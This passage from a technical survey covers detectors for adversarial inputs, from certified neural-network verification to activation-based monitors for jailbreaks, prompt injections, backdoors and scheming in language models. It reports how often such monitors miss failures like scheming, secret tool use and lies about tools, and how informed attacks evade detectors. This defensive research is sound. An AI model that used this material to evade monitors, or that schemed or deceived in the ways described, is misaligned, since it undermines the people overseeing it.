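This is the wrong guarantee for detecting adversarial examples, because if Δ is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the monitor is certain to accept every adversarial example made from a training image. In the toy layer, for instance, the attacked input (0.5, 0.5) gives the activations (0, 1.5), which lie in a corner of the widened box, so the monitor accepts it. Wong and Kolter's rule is certain to flag such an example. Both methods bound the activations that small changes can produce, but Cheng's is meant to ignore small changes, while Wong and Kolter's is meant to detect adversarial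 ones.

An envelope can still support a proof about the network's output. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes using a verifier on only the layers after the box. If the verifier proves that no point in the box leads to an unsafe output, the monitor only has to check that each new input's activations fall inside the box. An adversarial example might then pass the monitor, but it could not cause any output that the proof rules out.

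### Tighter bounds

Later methods bound the same set with different trade-offs between speed and precision. The cheapest is interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe the calculation for one layer. If the layer's inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, its weighted sums lie between

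Wm + b − |W|r and Wm + b + |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then sets any negative limit to zero. The method needs only two forward passes, but it loses all connections between neurons. In the example with two identical neurons, it gives each an output from 0 to 1 and a bound of −0.7 on the margin. Networks can nevertheless learn to have good interval bounds, and the low cost makes the method popular for training.

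CROWN and its successors build on backward passes like Wong and Kolter's. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to improve the bound, which is safe because every choice of slopes gives a valid bound. β-CROWN adds branch and bound, which splits the problem into easier cases. It takes a neuron that may be on or off and handles the two cases separately. In the two-neuron example, splitting at x = 0 is enough to remove the false alarm, because both neurons output 0 on one side and x on the other, so the margin is exactly 0.3 in each case.

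With N uncertain neurons, there may be 2^N cases to examine, so Baharlouei and colleagues consider β-CROWN too computationally intensive for large-scale training. A common compromise is to train with interval bounds and verify the finished network with the slower method.

### Verification in 2026

An annual competition measures progress in these methods. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

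The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable backward bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of two researchers.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of what splitting adds. It uses α-CROWN's bounds without branch and bound, and it proved 544 properties. The comparison exaggerates the difference because SuperSimple produced results on fewer benchmarks, and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that simple bounds could solve. Still, many properties seem to be true but impossible to prove with a single relaxation.

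The networks vary widely in size. Wong and Kolter's first experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST, which was the largest verified network they knew of at the time. The 2026 competition included VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but in only 18 problems, and in some of those the attacker could change just one pixel. Many current image models are vision transformers, but the benchmark for these used versions with about 70,000 parameters and around 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and set a budget of 1/255. Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of what a verifier can handle, because a larger budget or a less suitable training method leaves more neurons uncertain.

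A benchmark of robustly trained classifiers is more relevant to detection. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table includes the three standard-width networks and the wider network for the smaller CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The last column again gives the share of clean images that a Wong and Kolter-style rule would flag if it treated a timeout as an alarm.

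| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 17.5% to 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 25.1% to 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 21.7% to 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 13.4% to 72.2% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the network would misclassify more than two fifths of clean images and the rule would reject at least a fifth, although Ladner and colleagues describe these classifiers as state of the art. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, which has no certificate, is far more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Making a network provably robust on colour photographs still greatly reduces its accuracy.

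The verifier's speed limits the certified accuracy of the wider network. If every image that timed out were robust, that accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network under the same assumption, so nobody knows which network is more robust. A live detector has even less time, because it has to decide on every input as it arrives and can't spend 15 minutes on one image.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Some of these were invalid counterexamples, which would only cause false alarms in a detector, but a false proof would let an attack through. Rounding can also make results very close to a boundary differ between machines. The organisers aim to eventually require tools to output proofs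 that other software can check.

### Certified networks with a reject option

Wong and Kolter's rule requires running a verifier on every new input. A network with a reject option avoids this by learning a detector as part of the classifier. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter add an abstain class, a, to the usual classes. If its logit is the largest, the system rejects the input, so detection requires no computation beyond the ordinary forward pass.

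The verifier runs beforehand, on test images with known labels. For an image of class y, it tries to prove that

max(z_y, z_a) ≥ z_k

for every wrong class k and every input within the budget. The network may then classify an altered image correctly or reject it, but it can't give it a wrong class. This is an easier condition than certified classification, which requires z_y itself to win everywhere. The training objective combines the error on clean images with two worst-case errors, one that allows abstaining and one that doesn't.

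The proof covers only the images on which the verifier has succeeded. The certified share of the test set is an estimate of how often the protection will hold for new inputs, assuming these come from the same source as the test images. Wong and Kolter's rule doesn't need this assumption to catch attacks, since it checks each input separately.

With interval bounds on CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached a provable error below 63.63% at a budget of 8/255, with an error of 55.6% on clean images. At 16/255, the provable error was 67.92% and the clean error 66.37%. The method did better than interval-bound training without an abstain class, especially for large budgets. But the plain classifier in the 2026 benchmark has almost the same provable error at 8/255, 64.51%, and a clean error of only 42.81%. Part of that progress comes from a much stronger verifier, so the abstain class may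 still be useful, but better training and verification have since helped at least as much as the option to reject.

Baharlouei and colleagues extended the idea to several abstain classes, since different kinds of adversarial examples may need different detectors. An extra layer could in principle combine these detectors into a single abstain output, but it loosens the interval bounds. In a toy problem with 400 points, the verifier failed on 13 points with two abstain classes and on 21 with one abstain class and an extra layer.

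On CIFAR-10, a small network improved with up to four abstain classes, but with ten it did worse than with one, because most of the adversarial examples went to the same few classes. Penalizing unused abstain classes solved this. The method raised verified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 2% on MNIST, compared with a single abstain class.

Even on MNIST, networks that could reject inputs had higher error on clean images. At a very large budget of 0.4, projected gradient descent succeeded on 3.91% of images against the network with several abstain classes, 4.15% against the network with one, and 6.68% against a classifier trained with interval bounds alone. Their clean errors were 4.97%, 4.74% and 2.27%, respectively. The possible gain from rejection is also limited in principle, because *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves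 that a robust detector for budget ε yields a robust, though possibly very slow, classifier for budget ε/2.

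## Adversarial prompts as outliers in language models

The usual definition of an adversarial example and Wong and Kolter's guarantee both rely on a budget ε small enough to leave an image's true class unchanged. Text has no such budget, since a language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and an attacker can only replace, add or delete whole tokens. Replacing one word can reverse a text's meaning, as when "the offer is now valid" becomes "the offer is not valid", while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

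### Word substitutions

Early work on text dealt with classifiers, such as networks that label a film review as positive or negative. The attacker replaces a few words to change the label, and rules meant to preserve the meaning replace ε. For example, the attack TextFooler accepts a new sentence only if another network gives it a vector whose cosine similarity to the original's is above 0.5. This makes a change of meaning less likely but doesn't rule it out.

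In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), Yoo, Jang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's activations in the last hidden layer of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they used to classify reviews and news headlines. Some directions in this 768-dimensional space had variances of about 10⁻¹², so dividing by those variances greatly magnified small errors. They therefore kept only the main directions of variation and fitted each Gaussian to the most tightly clustered examples in its class.

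This detector had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and network, and fitting it required no adversarial examples. The other methods tested included a plain Gaussian, a score based on rare words, and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Yoo and colleagues compared detection rates at a false positive rate of 10%.

### Choosing a token and a layer

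Attackers of chat models usually want a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or other content that the model processes. Ordinary prompts are also far more varied than the images in a ten-class dataset, since they include recipes, legal questions and code in many languages.

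A language model computes a list of activations for every token at every layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model produces 3,200 lists. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so many detectors use the last token, whose activations can depend on the whole prompt.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of two classes, safe and unsafe. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the distance from harmless text while the model writes its answer, averaging over the last three tokens. This can reveal an attack that shows only in the answer, but only after the model has written part of that answer.

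### Detectors fitted only to harmless text

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes a simple detector that needs only 200 safe prompts. The detector finds the direction in which these prompts' last-token activations vary most, then measures the angle between this direction and a new prompt's activations. It treats the new prompt as suspicious if the angle is unusually large or small.

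The score separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 93.7% to 96.4% on six versions of two small Qwen models. Catching 90% of the harmful requests meant flagging about 7% to 13% of the ordinary ones. The score worked about as well on versions altered so they could no longer refuse requests. It also perfectly separated harmful requests from harmless ones that sound aggressive, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

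These results may not apply to disguised attacks, because the harmful requests were undisguised and all came from one collection, AdvBench. Their angles varied by only about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for ordinary prompts. AdvBench consists largely of short commands with similar wording, so the score may partly detect their style. Llorente-Saguer also used the harmful test prompts to choose the layer, although the AUC was above 88% at every layer.

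*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tested real jailbreaks on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method measures how the last prompt token's activations change from each layer to the next, scales each change by its normal spread, and combines all layers into one Mahalanobis distance. Fitting the method requires 200 clean examples and no attacks.

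Detection rates varied by attack and model:

- 92% to 100% for jailbreaks based on DAN, a well-known role-play template
- 62% to 100% for milder role-play
- 65.5% to 99% for GCG, which adds a machine-optimised string to the request
- 100% for injected text in emails and programming questions
- 43% to 100% for injected code in programming questions, where code is normal

Min and colleagues also tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger in the prompt. With the detector in place, triggers worked 0.7% to 4.2% of the time on average, excluding two models whose hidden behaviour also appeared on ordinary inputs. In the backdoor tests, the detector flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean inputs, although its threshold was meant to flag 10%.

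Jailbreaks caused their largest deviations in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones, though the evidence for this pattern is preliminary. If it holds, a detector that reads only one layer will miss some kinds of attacks.

### How much detection costs without labelled attacks

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared several outlier scores with a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. They used about 206,000 safe examples per model and read the last token of the model's response. The unsafe examples included harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks from eight attack algorithms.

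Their own detectors use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a list that typically contains 16,384. Similar inputs tend to use the same features. One detector sorts the safe examples into clusters and measures a new input's distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, using only the most commonly active features.

The table shows results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of unsafe examples caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

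| Method | AUC | Unsafe examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 84% to 91% | 41% to 64% |
| Distance from the nearest cluster | 86% to 94% | 26% to 68% |
| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 97% to 99% | 91% to 96% |

At this threshold, the outlier scores miss between a third and three quarters of the unsafe examples, while the trained classifier misses less than a tenth, even though the gap in AUC looks modest. On the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), every outlier score had an AUC below 80%.

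### Unusual but harmless prompts

Chen and colleagues then tested the cluster detector on two harmless datasets that were not used to build it, one of everyday sentence-completion problems and one of ordinary requests for help. At the threshold where it flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of the new inputs, depending on the model.

Adjusting the scores within each cluster reduced this to at most 4.1% and raised the AUC to between 96% and 99%. The adjustment used labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. But these labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test inputs, so the results don't show how the adjusted detector would handle another new topic or attack.

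Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested an outlier score alongside a guard model, a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. They excluded seven kinds of failure from the guard's training data, then added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard's last-layer activations, to the guard's score. The table gives the share of conversations that a 9-billion-parameter guard flagged, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

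| Conversations | Guard alone | Guard with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

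Average detection across the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure rose from 31% to 38%. The paper's averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also include the familiar unsafe conversations. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, while insecure code and deception about tools were almost never detected. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard's activations lose distinctions that its training data didn't require. If so, a new kind of conversation can still produce familiar activations.

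The Swahili result shows that an outlier score can badly confuse unfamiliar conversations with unsafe ones. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing average detection. This fix takes little data, but the developer has to discover each affected group of users first. When perplexity was added to the guard instead of the outlier score, it flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and improved detection nearly as much.

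Outlier detection can also miss a new attack if its prompts resemble those from a known source. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reports results for eleven attack methods held out from fitting. The detection rate for each method correlated at 0.98 with the average distance from its prompts to the nearest known source. The distance comes from the detector's own scores, so a strong correlation is partly to be expected.

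Testing several prompts together can show signs of an attack more clearly than testing one, as with the batch tests for images. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes comparing the hidden states of a batch of prompts with those of attack-free traffic. This could reveal an attacker who sends many variations of a request, even if each looks normal by itself.

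### Outlier scores and probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and is trained on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations. The trained classifier in Chen and colleagues' comparison is a probe of this kind, and Metzen and colleagues' detector did a similar job for images.

Suppose ordinary prompts have activations around (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and harmful content raises the first coordinate. A harmful request in English is at (3, 0) and a harmless message in Swahili is at (0, 6). A probe that measures the first coordinate scores them 3 and 0. Their distances from the centre are 3 and 6, so an outlier score based on distance ranks the harmless message as more suspicious than the harmful one. If the developer adds enough Swahili text to the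 reference data to raise the second coordinate's standard deviation to 4, the Swahili message's distance in standard deviations falls to 1.5, below the harmful request's 3.

The probe does better here because it was trained on examples of harm. Each new kind of harm may require more examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that detect requests involving hacking, and notes that extending them to biological weapons would take new training data, policies and evaluations.

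Probes trained to detect prompt injections can also learn other features of the conversation. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), standard probes on six models had a median AUC of 99% in the usual test. The AUC fell to 87% when the probes had to distinguish attacked conversations from matched clean versions. Training on such matched pairs raised it back to 98% for applications included in the training data.

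Google also had mixed results with its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers that need much more compute, but no single design was best under every change in the data. Results were better in *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, where probes for five kinds of misbehaviour had an AUC of 93.5% on benchmarks unlike their training data, with few false alarms.

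### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Outlier scores and probes mostly respond to what a prompt contains. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead checks how the model produced its output. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". An ideal detector would accept a strange prompt that the model handles normally, but flag an ordinary-looking prompt that triggers a backdoor. It would also flag a correct answer that the model reached in an unusual way.

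The research group EleutherAI tested this with "quirky" language models. In the original version, the model learned to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it named Bob. EleutherAI gave a detector only Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Alice's hard questions from Bob's. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a simple method achieved an average AUC of 95%, but it could have done so just by recognising the name.

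In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. They gave the detector four of the Alice-like names and tested it on twelve others. Mahalanobis distance then had an average AUC of 81.6% on Mistral 7B and 74.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, did slightly better, at 84.6% and 76.2%.

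On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance worked about as well when both characters' rules gave the same answer (82.8%) as when they gave different answers (79.0%). Detection therefore did not depend on the answer being wrong, which is desirable in a method meant to detect unusual reasons for an answer.

Detection performance varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the AUC averaged over detectors was between 86% and 97% for both models. On questions about city populations, it was 91% for Mistral but 49% for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for that task. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

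Johnston and colleagues also tried features closer to the model's reasoning. They used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if, for example, one part of the network had its average activation instead of its actual one. With the local outlier factor, these features gave an AUC of 85.0% on Mistral and 73.0% on Llama, so they had no consistent advantage over plain activations. Access to the unlabelled test questions as a group helped more, raising the best AUC to 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama.

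More elaborate descriptions of the activations did not help either. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, sparse autoencoders and normalising flows, which map activations to a simpler distribution, did about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Detection depended mainly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. The group concluded that a model could behave abnormally in important ways that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

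In an earlier round of EleutherAI's tests, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the leading principal components reduced the average AUC on Mistral from 87.1% to 79.6%. This supports Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that low-variance directions carry much of the signal. EleutherAI also tried Mahalanobis distance on adversarial images, where the AUC was about 80% for an ordinary classifier but no better than chance for one trained to resist attacks.

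*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The reference model never learns the suspect's hidden behaviour, so a large gap between the two models' activations suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

Attackers can evade detectors that use activations, so *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead measures how small random changes to a model's weights affect its errors. It makes many altered copies of the model and records each copy's error on trusted examples and on the output in question. If the output relies on the same internal processes as the trusted examples, the errors should rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests an anomaly. On language models with backdoors, the AUC was at least 98%, even for models designed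 to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. Researchers planted all of these backdoors, and unusual behaviour that develops during normal training may be harder to detect.

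## What detection scores measure, and what happens when the attacker knows the detector

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the inputs are adversarial. Attacks would be far rarer in most real systems, where nearly all of a detector's alarms could be false even if its test scores were excellent.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is adversarial. On average, 10,000 inputs then produce 0.95 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is true. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% improves this to about one in 106. For half the alarms to be true, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one clean input in 10,500.

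Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how many of the test inputs are adversarial. The original detector's precision is 95% when half of them are, but only 0.19% when one in 10,000 is. The F1 score also depends on this mix, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports both measures alongside the AUC. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that the AUC is not ideal either when one kind of input is much rarer than the other.

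Accuracy is even less informative. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or useless. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, such a detector could catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack while flagging 80% of clean inputs. They recommend reporting, at a minimum, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

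A detector can also have a good AUC but catch almost no attacks at the threshold a system would use. If every adversarial example scored higher than exactly 90% of clean inputs, the AUC would be 90%, but a threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs would catch none of the adversarial examples. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured something close to this for the detector in *Learning to Verify*. Against an informed L2 attack on SVHN, its AUC was 71.5%, but at a false positive rate of 5% it caught only 2.4% of attacks, about half as many as flagging inputs at random would. An informed attacker can cause this because an adversarial input can evade detection by scoring below the threshold, even if it still looks unusual.

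Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. But those attempts would raise about 13 alarms on average, compared with 0.7 for 14 clean inputs. A system that counts alarms per sender could therefore block the attacker.

### The border of an MNIST digit

A dataset can make a detector look better than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel applied principal component analysis to pixels and divided each image's value along a component by the spread of clean images along that component. Adversarial images varied far more than clean ones along the lowest-ranked components, where clean images barely differ. The AUC was 100% on MNIST against two attacks and between 92.8% and 100% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, every image made with the fast gradient method was more than 10 billion standard deviations from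 the clean average.

Carlini and Wagner traced the MNIST result to how the dataset's creators made the images. They centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last 74 components consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that adds even a trace of grey to the border therefore produces enormous values after the division. An attacker can avoid these values by leaving the border unchanged.

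Photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such blank border. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on CIFAR-10 with their own attack, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel got their good CIFAR-10 scores against weaker attacks, including single steps of 10/255, so both results can be right. The components revealed changes that particular attacks made to particular images, and other adversarial examples may not contain those changes.

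Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to make adversarial images with normal variation along the low-ranked components, but they failed for every MNIST digit and 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner later made adversarial images that left these components unchanged, so the earlier failure was due to the attack Hendrycks and Gimpel used.

The same artefact could arise in activation space. If a neuron is almost constant on the training images, even a small change in its activation produces a very large Mahalanobis distance, whether or not an attacker caused it. Yoo and colleagues had to discard such near-constant directions in their text detector.

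### Eight detectors under the same conditions

People who invent detectors usually choose the networks, attacks and competing detectors used in their tests. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors under the same conditions on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector. The table shows the share of attacks detected, with the lowest result across 18 attack settings on CIFAR-10.

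| Detector | What it examines | MNIST average | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 lowest | CIFAR-10 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | Last hidden layer and changes in output | 53.0% | 46.3% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| LID | Neighbour distances in each layer | 76.1% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| NIC | Activations within and between layers | 99.8% | 78.7% | 43.6% | 10.1% |
| DNR | Classifiers attached to several layers | 67.2% | 27.2% | 4.3% | 10.0% |
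| SFAD | Similar classifiers that can also abstain | 90.0% | 51.7% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| NSS | Statistics of pixel values | 77.2% | 47.9% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in output after simplifying the image | 94.6% | 43.9% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| MagNet | Errors in reconstructing the image | 78.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Every detector did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The ranking of the detectors is only approximate because their false positive rates differ. NIC ranked first, but it wrongly flagged one in ten clean images.

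The averages also depend on which attacks the testers included. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a detector's lowest score matters more than its average. Only NIC caught more than about a tenth of the adversarial images in its worst test. The lowest scores for LID and for density and dropout are partly due to their thresholds, since in those tests the detectors flagged almost no clean images either.

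NIC also detected every attack on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset on which every other detector tested had its worst average. A perfect score on such a difficult dataset needs independent confirmation. NIC was among the detectors that needed the most computation to train and run and the most space to store.

Aldahdooh and colleagues then made adversarial examples on a substitute network and used them against the original. LID had caught 98.6% of the examples that the basic iterative method made directly on the CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 16/255, but it caught only 1.3% of those made on the substitute. The detection rate for density and dropout together fell from 99.6% to 0.2%. The attacker knew less about the classifier, yet the examples were much harder to detect. One possible reason is that a direct attack pushes activations further beyond the normal range of the wrong class than an attack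 on a substitute does.

Aldahdooh and colleagues set up a website where others could add results, but no newer shared comparison seems to have become standard. *Provable Adversarial Detection*, from October 2026, still compares against its own selection of six rival methods, published between 2017 and 2024.

### One more condition to meet

An attacker who knows the detector must find an input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers that the attacker can adjust, and usually many different small changes fool the classifier, so some of them are likely to pass the detector too. Such an input doesn't always exist, however. Wong and Kolter's rule, for example, provably leaves none within its perturbation budget.

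Of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated with informed attacks, five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows how much the average L2 change grew when the attacker also had to avoid detection.

| Detector | Dataset | Change without detector | Change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
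| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

An L2 change of 0.227, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 0.004, or one step on the 0–255 scale, which nobody would see. On MNIST, evading the kernel density detector took a change of about 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly, which people begin to notice. Kernel density had already failed against oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner did not run an informed attack on that dataset.

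Dropout was the hardest of the ten detectors to evade. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times as large as usual, but people still could not see them, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector that was not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

### Detectors that had passed earlier tests

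Researchers responded by testing their own defences against attackers who knew how the defence worked. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, including some detectors. They got past all 13, even though most had come with such tests.

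One of the 13, a detector by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an input and measures how the logits change, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than clean images. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Under the new attack it caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time. A more elaborate version, which needs thousands of noisy copies of each image, did not help.

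Tramèr and colleagues explain why the detector looked strong. Attacks that minimise the change to an image stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the prediction again. Those that maximise the network's error go much further and make the network unusually confident. The detector could detect both extremes, but an adversarial example can also match an ordinary image in confidence and resistance to noise.

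*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) tested four more detectors that nobody had yet defeated. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier assigned the image the class chosen in advance and the detector accepted it. The table compares the original attack success rates with the best new ones at an L∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale.

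| Detector | Original tests | New tests, 5% false positives | New tests, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots planted during training | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Classifier trained on activations | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Comparison with a second network | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the attacks succeeded every time against all four detectors when the false positive rate was 5%. Even rejecting half of all clean images would have stopped fewer than half of these attacks.

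The honeypot detector's results depended heavily on the attack used to test it. It had an AUC of 99.4% against the fast gradient method but stopped none of the informed attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Its inventors confirmed that the examples from these attacks evaded it. The result for the neighbouring-pixel detector is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues tested a rebuilt version with a simpler final classifier.

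According to Bryniarski and colleagues, earlier attacks often used too much of the perturbation budget on one of their two goals, fooling the network and evading the detector. For example, an attack might produce an image that passed the detector by a wide margin but that the network still classified correctly. This counts as a failed attack, even if another image within the same budget would have met both goals.

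An attack can also fail because its search works poorly. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector left 60% of examples detected because its search was badly suited to the dropout score. Athalye and colleagues likewise attributed the failed attack on LID to a search that got stuck. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence for a detector unless the testers also show that their attack could defeat it.

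### Standards for testing

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a detector against strong iterative attacks and against attackers who know how it works, using more than one dataset, and publishing the code. Seven of the ten detectors they studied had no public code. Tramèr and colleagues add that testers must design the attack for the particular defence, since no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences they studied. Many of the original tests of those defences had reused an attack that defeated an earlier one.

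This warning also applies to the newer attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between layers, includes Bryniarski and colleagues' attack in its tests. This is a stronger evaluation than using oblivious attacks alone, but Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly.

Tramèr and colleagues also argued that nobody could automate the design of informed attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this claim with a benchmark for exploiting defences autonomously. Automated attacks would also help defenders find weaknesses in a detector before publishing it.

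### Larger changes and hidden detectors

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful if it forces the attacker to make larger changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a simple detector based on softmax probabilities did this. Attacks on CIFAR-10 needed an average L2 change of 1.08 to 2.82, instead of 0.43, to make these probabilities look normal, and they succeeded for only 63% to 83% of images. Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that combining several detectors would make attacks conspicuous.

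Carlini and Wagner's results support this reply on MNIST, where the kernel density and dropout detectors forced attackers to make changes that were almost visible. On CIFAR-10, the changes stayed invisible even when they grew fivefold. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks succeeded within the limits on the size of changes that the detectors' inventors had set. Making changes visible also offers little protection in an automated system where nobody looks at the images.

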